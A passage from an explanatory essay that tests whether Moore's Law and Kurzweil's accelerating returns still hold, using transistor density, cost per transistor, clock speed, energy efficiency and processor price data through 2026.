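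Ho's estimate leaves out reversible circuits, analogue computing, optical connections, and designs that compute inside the memory. It is the limit of one S-curve, and Kurzweil's argument is about the curves that come after. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates that the human brain is up to 100 times as energy-efficient as the best AI chips, but still about a million times less efficient than Landauer's limit allows. This estimate involves a lot of guesswork, because it compares a brain's work with arithmetic operations. If it is even roughly right, though, computers much more efficient than today's chips are physically possible, whether or not anyone can manufacture them.

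### Past forecasts of the end

In *Moore's Law hitting the wall in 10 years*, the cryptographer Hal Finney (2002) projected from the industry's schedule that transistor gates would be 10 nanometres long by 2012. Existing designs would not work at that size. A replacement such as carbon nanotubes would have to get from the laboratory into mass production within ten years, which he called "a crazy long shot". Otherwise, he wrote, Moore's Law would fail "or at least hiccup".

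In 2012 Intel was selling chips it called 22-nanometre. Five two-year generations from the 130 nanometres of 2002 lead to 23, so the industry had kept to the schedule, at least in the names of its processes. Scientific American's *Moore's Law* explained that Intel had needed a new transistor, in which the silicon stands up in fins. Finney was right that the old design would not be enough, but the solution was a reshaped silicon transistor rather than a new technology. The industry also had a hiccup, though a different one, when heat stopped clock speeds from rising in the mid-2000s.

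Moore kept pushing back his forecast of when the law would end. In 1995 he expected five more generations. In 2003 he thought another decade was "probably straightforward" (Kanellos 2003, *Moore's Law to rule for another decade*). In 2005 he gave it 10 to 20 more years, and in 2012 industry optimists, including Moore, still expected trouble in about a decade. Moore had himself explained this pattern by saying that he saw no end in sight but could see only a decade or so ahead. Forecasts of ten more years therefore reflected how far ahead the industry's researchers had planned and were very little help in locating the limit.

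In 2005, Moore said transistors could keep shrinking for another 10 to 20 years, and he expected manufacturers to go on making bigger chips after that. The Uncertain Future, an online forecasting tool from around 2008, turned this into a forecast that computing power per dollar would level off around 2015 or 2025, though Moore had not made a forecast about price. By Kurzweil's figures, computing power per dollar was still doubling every 16 months in 2023.

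Predictions that Moore's Law would slow have been more accurate than predictions that it would stop abruptly. In its 2010 roadmap, the industry expected the doubling time to lengthen to three years after 2013, according to Wikipedia's *Moore's law*. A later version of the article reports that chip designers saw progress fall slightly below Moore's pace from around 2010. It also reports that in September 2022 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, considered Moore's Law dead, while Intel's Pat Gelsinger did not.

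The chip analyst Dan Hutcheson spent decades arguing against predictions that Moore's Law was about to end. In Chip History's *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he compares belief in an approaching limit to a conspiracy theory and puts his own record at 38 to 0. That record is good evidence against confident predictions of when the law will end, but it cannot show that there is no limit, since every doubling of density leaves less room for further doublings.

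Hutcheson had also said in advance what would change his mind, writing with his father in 1996 that a permanent rise in the cost per bit would probably transform the industry. In *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, Hutcheson (2025) announced that the law had ended, because the cost of a given area of wafer was rising faster than density. His conclusion is stronger evidence than another warning from a habitual pessimist because he had resisted it for so long, but it applies only to the version of Moore's Law that concerns cost.

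### Six tests

Many of these forecasts are hard to score because nobody said beforehand what would count as the end. A fair test needs a quantity, a threshold, and a long enough period. Ten years seems about right, since the waves Burg and Ausubel described lasted 7 to 11 years, including pauses.

On a logistic curve, the percentage growth rate at the midpoint is half what it was at the start, so a reasonable threshold for a slowdown is a doubling time more than twice as long as before. A slowdown by itself does not show that a ceiling is near. In 1975 Moore revised the doubling time from one year to two, which is right at this threshold, and decades of growth followed. A trend has levelled off, rather than just slowed, if it takes more than ten years to double, which is growth of under about 7 percent a year.

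| Quantity | Earlier pace | Slowed if |
|---|---|---|
| Components per chip | Doubles every 2 years | Doubling takes over 4 years |
| Transistor density | Doubles every 33 months | Doubling takes over 5.5 years |
| Cost per transistor | Falls 20–30% a year | Cost per area rises over 30% for each doubling of density |
| Clock speed | Doubles every 2.5 years | Doubling takes over 5 years |
| Energy per operation | Halves every 2.7 years | Halving takes over 5.4 years |
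| Price-performance | Doubles every 16 months | Doubling takes over 32 months |

The threshold for cost comes from Moore, who in the 1990s expected the law to fail if the cost per area rose by more than 30 percent, as Hutcheson reports in *Moore's Law broken?* This presumably means 30 percent from one generation to the next. If density doubles while the cost per area rises by 30 percent, the cost per transistor falls to 1.3 / 2 = 65 percent of its previous level. If a generation takes two years, that is a fall of 19 percent a year.

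The economist Kenneth Flamm found that transistors had historically become 20 to 30 percent cheaper each year. This is almost exactly what happens if the cost per area stays constant: the cost per transistor falls 21 percent a year if density doubles every three years and 29 percent if it doubles every two. The threshold in Moore's rule is therefore just below the slowest normal pace. The rule is also based on density doubling. If density rises by only 7 percent, a 30 percent increase in cost per area makes each transistor 21 percent more expensive.

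The test should use prices adjusted for inflation. Hutcheson imagines two years of 4 percent inflation, which raise the cost per unit area by 8.2 percent, while density increases by 7 percent. The cost per transistor then rises by about 1 percent before adjusting for inflation, but falls by more than 6 percent after.

Each test bears on the claim of acceleration in a different way:

- **Components per chip.** Moore's 1965 count was for the chip with the cheapest components, as Semiconductor Digest stresses, so one giant chip should not count as a pass. Cerebras has built a chip with 1.2 trillion transistors by using most of a wafer. A slowdown here would end Moore's Law as he stated it, but computing could still grow if buyers used more chips.
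- **Transistor density.** A slowdown would show that miniaturisation was running out. It would not show that computers had stopped improving, because designers can also stack transistors or tailor circuits to a task.
- **Cost per transistor.** If this stopped falling, computing would lose its main source of cheapness for half a century, and further gains per dollar would have to come from better design. Those gains could still be large for a while.
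- **Clock speed.** The earlier pace comes from Katti and colleagues, who report a rise from a few megahertz to 3 or 4 gigahertz by the early 2000s, or about ten doublings in roughly 25 years. A plateau matters for work that has to happen one step at a time. It matters much less for work that many processors can share.
- **Energy per operation.** A plateau would eventually tie the growth of computing to the growth of electricity supply. The test has to keep the precision of the numbers fixed, since moving from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic can save a factor of 16 without any improvement in the transistors.
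- **Price-performance.** This is the test that matters most for Kurzweil, who rests his case on it. A slowdown lasting ten years would contradict his law of accelerating returns even if all the other trends continued.

Passing all six tests would show that growth was continuing, but Kurzweil also claims that the doubling time is getting shorter. His 2001 formula put it at 0.9 years, or about 11 months, by 2023, so price-performance that kept doubling every 16 months would pass the test in the table but still count against the formula. The tests also cannot show whether progress in medicine, transport or energy is speeding up.

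## Transistor density and cost per transistor

Transistor counts are still rising at nearly the pace Moore predicted in 1975. The Stochastic Parrot's *Moore’s law, checked against 247 real chips* (2026), an automated analysis, fitted trend lines to the microprocessors in Wikipedia's table of transistor counts, excluding one laboratory device.

| Period | Chips | Doubling time | 95% confidence interval |
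|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–2026 | 247 | 2.12 years | 2.05–2.20 years |
| 1970–2009 | 123 | 2.08 years | 1.95–2.23 years |
| 2009–2026 | 124 | 2.44 years | 1.96–3.24 years |
| 2017–2026 | 76 | 1.87 years | 1.51–2.44 years |

All of these intervals lie below four years, the doubling time that would count as a slowdown in components per chip. Growth looks slower after 2009 than before, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six.

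Chips have scattered much more widely around the trend since 2009. The trend line accounts for 88 percent of the variation in the early period but only 35 percent in the late one. Part of that drop is expected because the late period is less than half as long, so the same scatter is larger relative to the total rise. If the chips were evenly spaced over the years, unchanged scatter would have cut the figure to about 50 percent. The Stochastic Parrot gives the changing mix of chips in the table as the most likely cause of the wider scatter. Nearly every early entry is a processor on a single piece of silicon, while the later ones include phone chips, graphics processors and server modules made of several pieces.

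*Chips in the Flatland* (Trakarnvanich, Sanchali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apple's M3 Ultra has 184 billion transistors, but Apple makes it by joining two dies in one package, so each die has about 92 billion. Counting the pair as one chip adds a doubling, or two years of Moore's Law, without any improvement in how Apple's supplier makes transistors.

Manufacturers used to raise the transistor count by making dice bigger, but the largest dice have nearly reached the maximum size that can be printed in one exposure. A lithography machine prints a circuit onto the wafer from a patterned plate called a reticle, and it can expose at most about 858 square millimetres at once. Nvidia's H100 measures 814 square millimetres. Burg and Ausubel's figures imply that growth in die area supplied a quarter of the doublings in transistor count after the early 1970s, so manufacturers are losing a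 considerable source of growth.

Packages can still grow. In April 2026, TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's most advanced chips, was producing packages 5.5 times the size of a reticle. For 2028 it plans packages of 14 reticles, with room for about ten large computing dice and 20 stacks of memory (TSMC, 2026). That would double package size about every 18 months without any change to the transistors. But ten dice use ten times as much silicon as one, so bigger packages don't increase transistor density and do little to reduce the cost per transistor.

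Moore's Law therefore passes the first test if "chip" means everything in one package. If a single die is already as large as the reticle allows, its transistor count can rise only as fast as density does.

### Density from N5 to A14

TSMC's process names, read as lengths, overstate the gain in transistor density from N5 to N2. N5, N3 and N2 suggest 5, 3 and 2 nanometres, and the A in A16 and A14 stands for the ångström, a tenth of a nanometre. Shrinking transistors in proportion, from 5 to 2 nanometres, would raise density more than sixfold. By TSMC's figures, density has not quite doubled between N5 and N2, even for logic, the circuits that calculate. The gain is smaller still for a typical chip, which also carries memory and analogue circuits.

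| Step | Gain in logic density | Gain for a mixed chip | Production of the newer process |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 to N3E | about 1.6× | 1.3× | 2023 |
| N3E to N2 | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | late 2025 |
| N2P to A16 | not stated | up to 1.10× | planned for late 2026 |
| N2 to A14 | over 1.2× | about 1.2× | planned for 2028 |

N3E is the main version of N3, and N2P is an improved N2 with the same design rules. The 1.6-fold logic gain at N3E is TSMC's own figure, and Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Reveals 2nm Node* reports the smaller gain for a mixed chip. TSMC also publishes the figures for A16, for A14's logic, and for N2P, whose gains match those of N2. The 20 percent figure for a whole A14 chip comes from a conference paper that TSMC is due to present on 12 December 2026. IT之家's *台积电将于IEDM2026首次公开A14工艺细节* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the paper.

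Intel's competing process, 18A, went into volume production in 2025. Intel advertises up to 30 percent higher chip density than its previous process, Intel 3, a larger step than TSMC's from N3E to N2. The next version, 18A-P, is design-compatible with 18A. It improves performance by 9 percent at the same power, or energy efficiency by over 18 percent at the same performance, according to *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026).

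Older steps were much bigger. TSMC says N7 has three times the logic density of N16. N16 entered production in 2015 and N7 in 2018, so logic density was doubling in just under two years. From N5 in 2020 to A14 in 2028, the gains in the table multiply to 2.3-fold for logic, a doubling time of 6.6 years, and 1.8-fold for a mixed chip, a doubling time of 9.5 years.

Both figures exceed the 5.5 years that would count as a slowdown in density, and the figure for mixed chips is just short of the ten years that would count as levelling off. The slowdown is hard to dispute, because manufacturers have every reason to advertise the largest gain they can. It is less certain that the slowdown will last, because the period covers eight years rather than the ten the test requires, it includes a forecast for A14, and starting it in 2018 would include the large step from N7 to N5.

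The next steps on TSMC's schedule are small too. A13, due in 2029, saves 6 percent of the area of an A14 chip, a density gain of about 6 percent. N2U, a further version of N2 due in 2028, adds 2 to 3 percent to logic density. TSMC intends both as cheap improvements for customers who want to reuse an existing design, not as full generations.

### The memory that stopped shrinking

A mixed chip gains less than its logic does because its parts shrink at different rates. TSMC's standard example is half logic, 30 percent memory and 20 percent analogue circuits, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 2nm N2 process node enters production this year* explains. Suppose those are shares of the area on N5, and only the logic shrinks when the design moves to N3E. The new area, as a fraction of the old, is

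0.5 / 1.6 + 0.3 + 0.2 ≈ 0.81.

The chip's density rises by a factor of only 1 / 0.81, or about 1.23, even though its logic is 1.6 times as dense. TSMC's actual gain was 1.3, so the other parts shrank a little too.

SRAM, the fast memory that processors use for their caches, stores each bit in six transistors. 快科技's *打破8年停滞！台积电A14工艺传实现全球最小SRAM单元尺寸* (2026) reports that TSMC's densest SRAM cell has stayed at about 0.021 square micrometres since the N5 process entered production in 2020. The later N3 and N2 processes made logic denser but left the memory cell practically unchanged.

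In Tuomi's data, extra cache made Intel's transistor counts look better because memory packed so tightly. In recent processes, memory has limited density gains, and its share of the chip grows as logic shrinks. If the standard chip moved from N5 to N2 and only its logic got smaller, memory would grow from 30 percent of the area to 39 percent, and logic would fall from half to about a third. Each further improvement in logic density would then raise the density of the whole chip by less.

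Designers have still raised memory density somewhat without shrinking the cells, by saving space in the circuits that read and write them. TSMC gives the densest SRAM block on N2 as about 38 megabits per square millimetre, whereas cells of 0.021 square micrometres packed edge to edge would store about 48. The read and write circuits therefore take up roughly a fifth of the block.

A14 is supposed to end the stall. Its memory cell is smaller than 0.017 square micrometres, a reduction of over 19 percent, so about 24 percent more cells would fit in a given area. The smaller cell would also explain why A14, unlike N3E and N2, improves the density of a mixed chip about as much as that of its logic. Still, a 24 percent gain between 2020 and 2028 is equivalent to doubling every 26 years. At that rate, memory cells would become about 14 times as dense in a century, roughly the gain that the 1975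 version of Moore's Law would produce in eight years.

### What a wafer costs

A denser process makes transistors cheaper only if the finished wafer does not go up in price by more than density does. If yield changes too, the rule is

change in cost per transistor = change in wafer cost ÷ (change in density × change in yield).

In Hutcheson's example, wafer cost rises by 8.2 percent and density by 7 percent, so cost per transistor rises by about 1 percent (1.082 / 1.07). Hutcheson thought 8.2 percent was optimistic, because it allowed for general inflation but not for more complicated manufacturing. Density gains in real processes are only slightly larger than in his example. A customer moving a mixed chip from N3E to N2 pays more per transistor if the wafer costs over 15 percent more. For a move from N2P to A16, that threshold is at most 10 percent.

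One reason wafers cost more is extreme ultraviolet lithography (EUV), which prints the finest layers with light of a very short wavelength. Air and glass absorb this light, so the machines work in a vacuum and steer it with mirrors. Each machine costs well over $100 million. At first, EUV also saved some money by simplifying production. TSMC says its first EUV process used fewer masking layers and a simpler sequence of steps than its N7 process.

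Since then, changes to the transistor itself have added manufacturing steps. In N2, the gate wraps all the way around thin sheets of silicon, so it controls the current better than it did in earlier designs, which used upright fins. A16 also moves the power wiring to the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for signals on the front but requires building on both sides of the silicon. The first version of A14 keeps its power wiring on the front, partly because many products would gain little from the more expensive arrangement, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC unveils 1.4nm technology*.

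Factories have become more expensive as a result. *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* (Bajarin, 2026) estimates that capacity for 50,000 wafers a month cost about $16 billion at N5 and costs $28 to $30 billion at N2 and A16. Manufacturers could reuse 60 to 70 percent of their equipment at the last major transition but can reuse much less now. A factory of that size makes three million wafers if it runs full for five years, so building it costs about $5,300 per wafer at N5 and about $9,700 at N2 or A16, excluding materials, electricity and staff.

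Using a model based on this and other inputs, Ben Bajarin estimates that a billion transistors on a large AI die cost about $5.40 to make on N5 and about $11 on A16. By his account, the cost per transistor was already nearly flat before N2 and is now rising. He is more confident that it is rising than he is in the exact figures, and gives a range for A16 from the high single digits to the low teens of dollars.

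The figure of $11 per billion transistors is hard to reach from published numbers. TSMC's density gains from N5 to A16 multiply to about 1.64 for a mixed chip, so the cost per transistor would double only if each square millimetre of working silicon cost about 3.3 times as much. Bajarin's factory costs rise only 1.8-fold, and even $8 per billion transistors would require a 2.4-fold increase. Lower yields on big dies and smaller density gains for AI chips than for TSMC's standard example could explain some of the difference. Bajarin's model also depends on wafer prices, so it may include TSMC's profit as well as its costs. A rise in cost per transistor is easier to believe than the size of the increase, because factory costs alone have risen faster than the density of a mixed chip.

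Hutcheson had declared Moore's Law dead on the same grounds in October 2025. He defined the original law as one of supply and demand, in which lower prices create new uses. He proposed a new version in which better materials and smaller features make chips more valuable, and customers pay more for each chip because it earns them more.

Hutcheson and Bajarin are commercial analysts who sell their detailed figures to the industry and to investors. TSMC does not publish a list of wafer prices, so outsiders cannot easily check their figures. Their agreement is some evidence that they are right, but both draw on much the same industry information. On their evidence, the third test gives the clearest result of the three. Even a flat cost per transistor fails Moore's 30 percent rule.

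The end of falling transistor costs does less damage to AI than it seems to, because silicon accounts for a small part of the price of AI chips. At $5.40 per billion, the 80 billion transistors on an H100, which Nvidia's supplier makes on a variant of N5, would cost about $430. Ho and colleagues put the chip's 2023 price at $30,000, so doubling the cost per transistor would add about 1.4% to it. Bajarin therefore expects AI customers to absorb the increase, and says that without them the end of falling costs would have drastically slowed the most advanced processes. Makers of cheap phones and household electronics, who benefited most from falling costs, are much less able to absorb the increase.

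### Chiplets and stacked transistors

When transistors shrink slowly, chipmakers can still improve chips in several ways, most commonly by replacing one large die with several small ones, called chiplets, that work together in a package. This reduces waste for the same reason that simple circuits had better yields in 1965. If fatal flaws are scattered at random across a wafer, averaging one per ten square centimetres, a die of eight square centimetres has none e^(−0.8) of the time, or 45 percent. A chiplet of two square centimetres has none 82 percent of the time, and the manufacturer can discard the bad ones before assembly. The cost of working silicon therefore falls by 45 percent, although the cost of assembly offsets some of the saving.

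Chiplets offer this saving only once, because when dice are already small enough for yields near 100 percent, making them smaller gains nothing. Assembly can also fail. Bajarin points out that memory dice that all work on their own may still make a faulty stack, and AI chips depend on stacked memory.

Manufacturers can place finished dice on top of each other as well as side by side. TSMC plans to offer A14 dice stacked on A14 dice from 2029. A more ambitious idea is to stack the transistors inside a single die. Digital circuits use transistors in complementary pairs, one n-type and one p-type, which normally sit next to each other. Building one on top of the other could reduce their area by up to half.

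Several companies showed such devices in June 2026. The VLSI Symposium's programme lists Samsung transistors with gates 42 nanometres apart and an Intel version at 45 nanometres. Today's gates are about 48 nanometres apart, so nearly all of the gain would come from stacking. Intel used its stacked pairs to build inverters, the simplest logic circuits, which turn a one into a zero. *IBM breaks sub-1nm barrier with 3D nanostack transistor platform* (Chen, 2026) reports that IBM announced a stacked design called Nanostack in the same month and said it would allow at least a decade of further scaling. IBM's 0.7-nanometre label is again a name rather than a measurement.

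A roadmap from imec, a Belgian research centre that works with most of the big chipmakers, also shows stacked transistors becoming viable at the 0.7-nanometre node. The roadmap runs to 2038, according to *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038* (Shilov, 2026).

Stacking logic transistors could keep density per unit of area on Moore's Law for a few more doublings without making a transistor any cheaper. Flash memory suggests that stacking could in principle continue for a long time. Kioxia and Sandisk have bonded two arrays of 218 layers each and are aiming for more than 1,000. But flash makers etch holes through many layers at once, so an extra layer adds relatively little work. Engineers have to build each layer of logic transistors largely separately, and heat from the lower layers has to escape through the upper ones. If stacking had to supply every doubling, the number of layers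 would go from two to four to eight, and the cost of a finished wafer would rise nearly as fast.

### Chips three atoms thick

Silicon is becoming a limitation. When a silicon channel is only a few nanometres thick, its rough surfaces slow the electrons passing through it. Two-dimensional materials avoid this because they form sheets three atoms thick with no broken bonds at the surface. The leading candidates are molybdenum disulphide for n-type transistors and tungsten diselenide for p-type ones.

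In June 2026, imec, the lithography company ASML and TSMC reported making transistors from both materials with standard production tools. The gates were 28 nanometres long, and 94 percent of the devices worked (James, 2026, *Post-silicon era gets closer*). This is progress toward manufacturing, but a 94 percent yield is far too low. At that yield, only about one in 490 circuits of 100 transistors would work. In the simple model of Moore's cost argument, the cost per component would be lowest in a circuit of about 16 components, which is between Moore's figures for 1962 and 1965.

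Trakarnvanich and colleagues propose a standard for when these materials have beaten silicon. Transistors with a gate shorter than 10 nanometres would have to match or exceed silicon on at least three of five measures at once. The measures include how much current the transistors carry, how sharply they switch off and how much they vary from one device to the next. No published demonstration had met this standard by May 2026, and the best results at that size came from single devices rather than large samples. Whole circuits are also at an early stage. A molybdenum disulphide chip from 2025, the laboratory device that The Stochastic Parrot left out of its trend, had 5,931 transistors, slightly more than Intel's 8080 had in the 1970s.

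This is how far each of these technologies had come by early December 2026:

| Technology | Status |
|---|---|
| N2 and 18A | In production since 2025 |
| Packages of 5.5 reticles | In production |
| A16 | Production planned for the last quarter of 2026 |
| A14 | Customers designing chips; production planned for 2028 |
| Packages of 14 reticles | Planned for 2028 |
| A14 dice stacked on A14 dice | Planned for 2029 |
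| Stacked transistor pairs | Laboratory devices and simple circuits |
| Two-dimensional materials | Laboratory devices and small processors |

The plans for the next two or three years can largely be trusted. N2 entered production in the quarter TSMC had promised, with a slightly larger density gain than it first announced. A14's date has not moved since TSMC (2025) unveiled the node, and Shilov (2026) reports in *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* that the company has since released a nearly final design kit for it. More unusual products are less predictable. In 2025 TSMC scheduled a wafer-sized system called SoW-X for 2027, and a year later it gave 2029 as the date for a 40-reticle version.

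### Huawei's proposal to measure delay

The Chinese electronics company Huawei cannot buy EUV machines because of export controls, so it has little hope of matching TSMC's smallest transistors. It has instead proposed measuring progress by τ (tau), the time a signal takes to travel along a chip's critical paths. Tingbo He (2026) argues for this measure in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, on the grounds that the industry never wanted small transistors for their own sake.

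The proposal addresses a problem that Dennard's group noted in 1974, that signals cross a scaled-down wire no faster than before. A wire's delay depends on its resistance multiplied by its capacitance. Both are proportional to its length, so halving the length of a plain wire cuts its delay to about a quarter. Huawei's method, LogicFolding, splits a circuit across two layers of silicon and joins them with tens of millions of vertical links 1.5 micrometres apart. A signal that used to cross the chip can then go directly to the other layer. Wires on the folded paths became 20 percent shorter in typical processor cores and up to 70 percent shorter on some critical paths.

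Huawei applied this to a phone chip, Kirin 2026, and reports a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from about 155 million in its predecessor. The previous three years of shrinking had brought a similar gain. At equal performance, the folded chip's main processor core used 41 percent less power and its AI processor 66 percent less. The signal processor also used less power, but its area shrank by a larger proportion, so its power per square millimetre rose by 24 percent.

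Huawei calculates density from a folded block's footprint, so it counts the area only once even though the block has two layers. If both layers covered the whole chip, each would have about 119 million transistors per square millimetre, fewer than the single layer had before. Huawei folded only selected circuits, so the real numbers are more complicated, but two layers always use more silicon than one layer with the same footprint. The smaller footprint is a great benefit to a phone maker short of space, but it does not necessarily lower the cost per transistor.

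Delay is a reasonable thing to measure and is closer to what users notice than a transistor count, though it also suits a company that cannot make smaller transistors. A shorter delay does not have to make a chip faster. Tingbo He explains that Huawei used most of the time it saved to lower the voltage, which is why the AI processor could do the same work at a clock speed 63 percent lower. One folded product and early measurements from its successor are too little evidence to show how quickly delay can keep falling. They provide fewer data points than the five Moore had when he made his first forecast.

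## Speed, energy and price per computation

While Dennard scaling held, shrinking transistors made computers faster, cheaper and more energy-efficient. Since it stopped holding in the mid-2000s, clock speeds have levelled off and energy efficiency has improved more slowly. Economists' estimates of how fast processor prices fell after 2009 range from about 4 percent to 42 percent a year.

### Why clock speeds stopped rising

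A circuit uses energy every time it switches, because it has to charge or discharge a small capacitance. The switching power of a chip is roughly

power = number of transistors × C × V² × f,

where C is the capacitance per transistor, V the voltage and f the clock speed. Only some of the transistors switch in any one cycle, but that does not affect how power changes as they shrink. Here is what happens to each term, per unit of chip area, when engineers divide the transistors' dimensions by κ:

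| | Voltage falls (Dennard scaling) | Voltage fixed | Voltage and clock fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of transistors | × κ² | × κ² | × κ² |
| Capacitance of each | ÷ κ | ÷ κ | ÷ κ |
| Voltage squared | ÷ κ² | same | same |
| Clock speed | × κ | × κ | same |
| Power per unit area | same | × κ² | × κ |

A typical new generation made transistors 30 percent shorter, so the scaling factor κ was about 1.4. If the voltage stays fixed while the clock keeps speeding up, each generation doubles the heat per square millimetre of silicon.

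The voltage had to stop falling because transistors never switch off completely. A transistor turns on when the gate reaches a certain voltage, its threshold. Below the threshold some electrons still have enough heat energy to get through, and this leakage current shrinks exponentially as the gate voltage drops. Reducing the leakage tenfold takes at least

(kT / q) × ln 10 ≈ 0.026 × 2.3 ≈ 0.06 volts

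at room temperature, where q is the charge of an electron and kT is the heat energy that also sets Landauer's limit. Making the transistor smaller does not change this number. With a threshold of 0.3 volts, an ideal transistor at zero gate voltage leaks a hundred-thousandth of the current it carries at the threshold. Dennard scaling with κ = 2 would cut the threshold to 0.15 volts, and the leakage would be about 300 times as large. On a chip with hundreds of millions of transistors, that wastes a lot of power even when the chip is doing nothing.

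Engineers could instead keep the threshold and lower only the supply voltage, but transistors would then switch more slowly, because their current depends on how far the supply exceeds the threshold. Current also leaked through the insulation under the gate. Under Dennard's rule, this layer had to get thinner along with the transistor's other dimensions, and by the early 2000s it was only a few atoms thick, so electrons could tunnel through it.

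*Measuring Moore's Law* (Flamm 2021) dates the end of rising clock speeds to 2003–04, when removing the extra heat would have required expensive cooling. Intel and other manufacturers gave up designs that relied on a faster clock, and clock speeds fell in their next designs. IBM's fastest mainframe processor reached 5.5 gigahertz in 2012 with advanced cooling, but later ones ran more slowly. Katti and colleagues describe speeds as stuck at about 3 to 4 gigahertz for nearly two decades.

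Clock speed counts as levelling off when it takes ten years to double. Even if the best desktop processors had gone from 3 gigahertz to 6 in the 20 years after 2004, that doubling would have taken twice as long. If speed had kept doubling every two and a half years, as it did earlier, a 3.5-gigahertz processor from 2004 would have had a successor running at about 1,500 gigahertz by 2026.

The chip industry did not expect clock speeds to level off. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil reproduced the industry's roadmap, which showed them continuing to rise. One participant in *Is technological change accelerating?* pointed out in 2010 that, by the book's figures, clock speeds should have passed 11 gigahertz in 2009. (The comment says megahertz, presumably by mistake.) The actual figure was about a third of that. The forecast was a modest extrapolation, since going from 3.5 gigahertz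 in 2004 to 11 in 2009 means doubling every three years, a little slower than before.

### More processors on each chip

Manufacturers could still double the number of transistors, so they used them to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. This helps only if the software can divide its work among them. Amdahl's law gives the most that a program can gain:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / n),

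where p is the fraction of the work that can be shared and n is the number of cores. If 90 percent can be shared, 16 cores make a program 6.4 times as fast and 32 cores make it 7.8 times as fast. No number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

Heat limits this approach too. With voltage and clock fixed, power per unit area still rises 1.4-fold each generation. If the cooling stays the same, only about 71 percent of the chip can run at full speed after one generation and about half after two. Engineers call the part that has to stay off "dark silicon." Flamm cites a projection that it would reach half the chip by 2018, and notes that desktop computers were already slowing down when all their cores were busy.

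Flamm measured the effect on users with tests from the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC), a non-profit organisation. The tests time real tasks, such as compressing video or predicting the weather. These are the yearly gains for Intel's desktop processors:

| Period | One program, integer arithmetic | One program, decimal arithmetic | Several integer programs at once |
|---|---|---|---|
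| 1995–2000 | 58% | 64% | 62% |
| 2000–2004 | 33% | 34% | 47% |
| 2005–2012 | 17% | 25% | 25% |
| 2013–2016 | 17% | 24% | 24% |

In the late 1990s, performance on a single integer program doubled every 18 months, as the popular version of Moore's Law says. By 2005, doubling took about 4.4 years. Katti and colleagues say that the performance of a single core has been essentially flat since 2010. Flamm's figures contradict this, at least up to 2016, although some of the gain may have come from software that automatically splits one program across several cores.

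People seemed to notice the difference. Intel's chief executive said in 2016 that customers were replacing their PCs every five or six years, rather than every four, as before.

### Energy per operation

In 2010 Jonathan Koomey, who studies the electricity use of computers, reported that the number of computations per joule had doubled about every 1.57 years since the 1950s. This became known as Koomey's law. In 2016 he and Sam Naffziger found that after 2000 the doubling time had lengthened to about 2.6 years.

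At the new pace, the energy efficiency of computing improves 14-fold in a decade, compared with 83-fold at the old pace. From 2000 to 2026, the new pace makes computing about 1,000 times as energy-efficient, rather than the roughly 97,000 times it would have reached at the old pace.

The end of Dennard scaling explains a slowdown of about this size. The energy of one switching event is proportional to C × V², where C is capacitance and V is voltage. When a transistor's dimensions shrink by a factor of κ, this energy falls by a factor of κ³ if voltage falls in proportion, but only by κ if voltage is fixed. If transistor density doubles every two years, the energy halves every 1.3 years in the first case and every four years in the second. Koomey and Naffziger's figure of 2.6 years is between the two, which makes sense because voltages did fall somewhat and designers found other savings.

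Good design can improve energy efficiency faster than the average rate for a while. The chip maker AMD reported that its laptop processors became 31.7 times as energy-efficient between 2014 and 2020, a doubling every 1.2 years. Koomey checked the data and credited better design and optimisation.

Supercomputers show a similar slowdown. The Top500 list has ranked the fastest ones twice a year since 1993 by how quickly they solve large sets of linear equations. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (high-performance computing), by Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues (2025), finds that growth in speed slowed in 2013 but remained exponential, with speed doubling every two years since. An earlier study by the list's compilers, limited to machines with only one kind of processor, found that the slowdown began in 2008.

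The Top500 reflects buying habits as well as chip improvements. Only about 100 new machines a year have entered the list since 2020, about a fifth of the list. If owners wait longer to replace their machines, the list improves more slowly even if chips keep improving at the same rate. The listed machines' average electricity use also rose from 2018 to 2023, so some of their growth in speed came from using more power. Entry is voluntary, and many owners of large computers never submit them.

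A companion list, the Green500, ranks the same machines by efficiency and avoids some of these problems. Its best score rose from 4.5 billion operations per second per watt in late 2013 to 65.4 billion in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. Benhari and colleagues add that the most recent lists showed little further gain.

Energy efficiency passes its test comfortably because it would count as slowing only if energy per operation took more than five years to halve, about twice as long as it has taken since 2000. Doubling Koomey's original 1.57 years instead would lower the threshold to 3.1 years, and efficiency would still pass, but by much less.

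### The dispute over processor prices

The American government's Producer Price Index tracks what manufacturers charge. Its series for microprocessors fell by 48 percent a year from 2000 to 2004 but by only 6 percent a year from 2009 to 2013. *How Fast Are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2017) argues that this slowdown in the price decline was mostly a measurement error.

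The official price index appears to follow the list price of the same chip from one date to the next. This worked while Intel cut the price of old chips whenever better ones came out. Every desktop chip Intel introduced in 2000 and 2001 had a price cut within a year, compared with about 60 percent of those introduced from 2004 to 2009 and about 20 percent of later ones.

Suppose a chip's price stays at $300, and a new chip that is 40 percent faster goes on sale at the same price. A price index that tracks individual chips would show no change, but the price of a given amount of performance would have fallen by 29 percent.

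Byrne and colleagues instead estimated how price depends on a chip's SPEC score. They used only prices from each chip's first year, since Intel might be giving secret discounts on older models. They also tried other versions, including one that replaced the SPEC score with technical features such as clock speed and cache size. The yearly price falls were:

| Index | 2000–2004 | 2004–2009 | 2009–2013 |
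|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | 48% | 26% | 6% |
| SPEC score, first-year prices | 42% | 46% | 42% |
| SPEC score, all prices | 40% | 42% | 27% |
| Technical features, first-year prices | 41% | 18% | 14% |

The slowdown disappears in their preferred index (the second row) but returns if the index uses technical features in place of performance. They think the features are misleading, because an index that relies heavily on clock speed will show hardly any improvement after 2004, when designers were raising performance in other ways.

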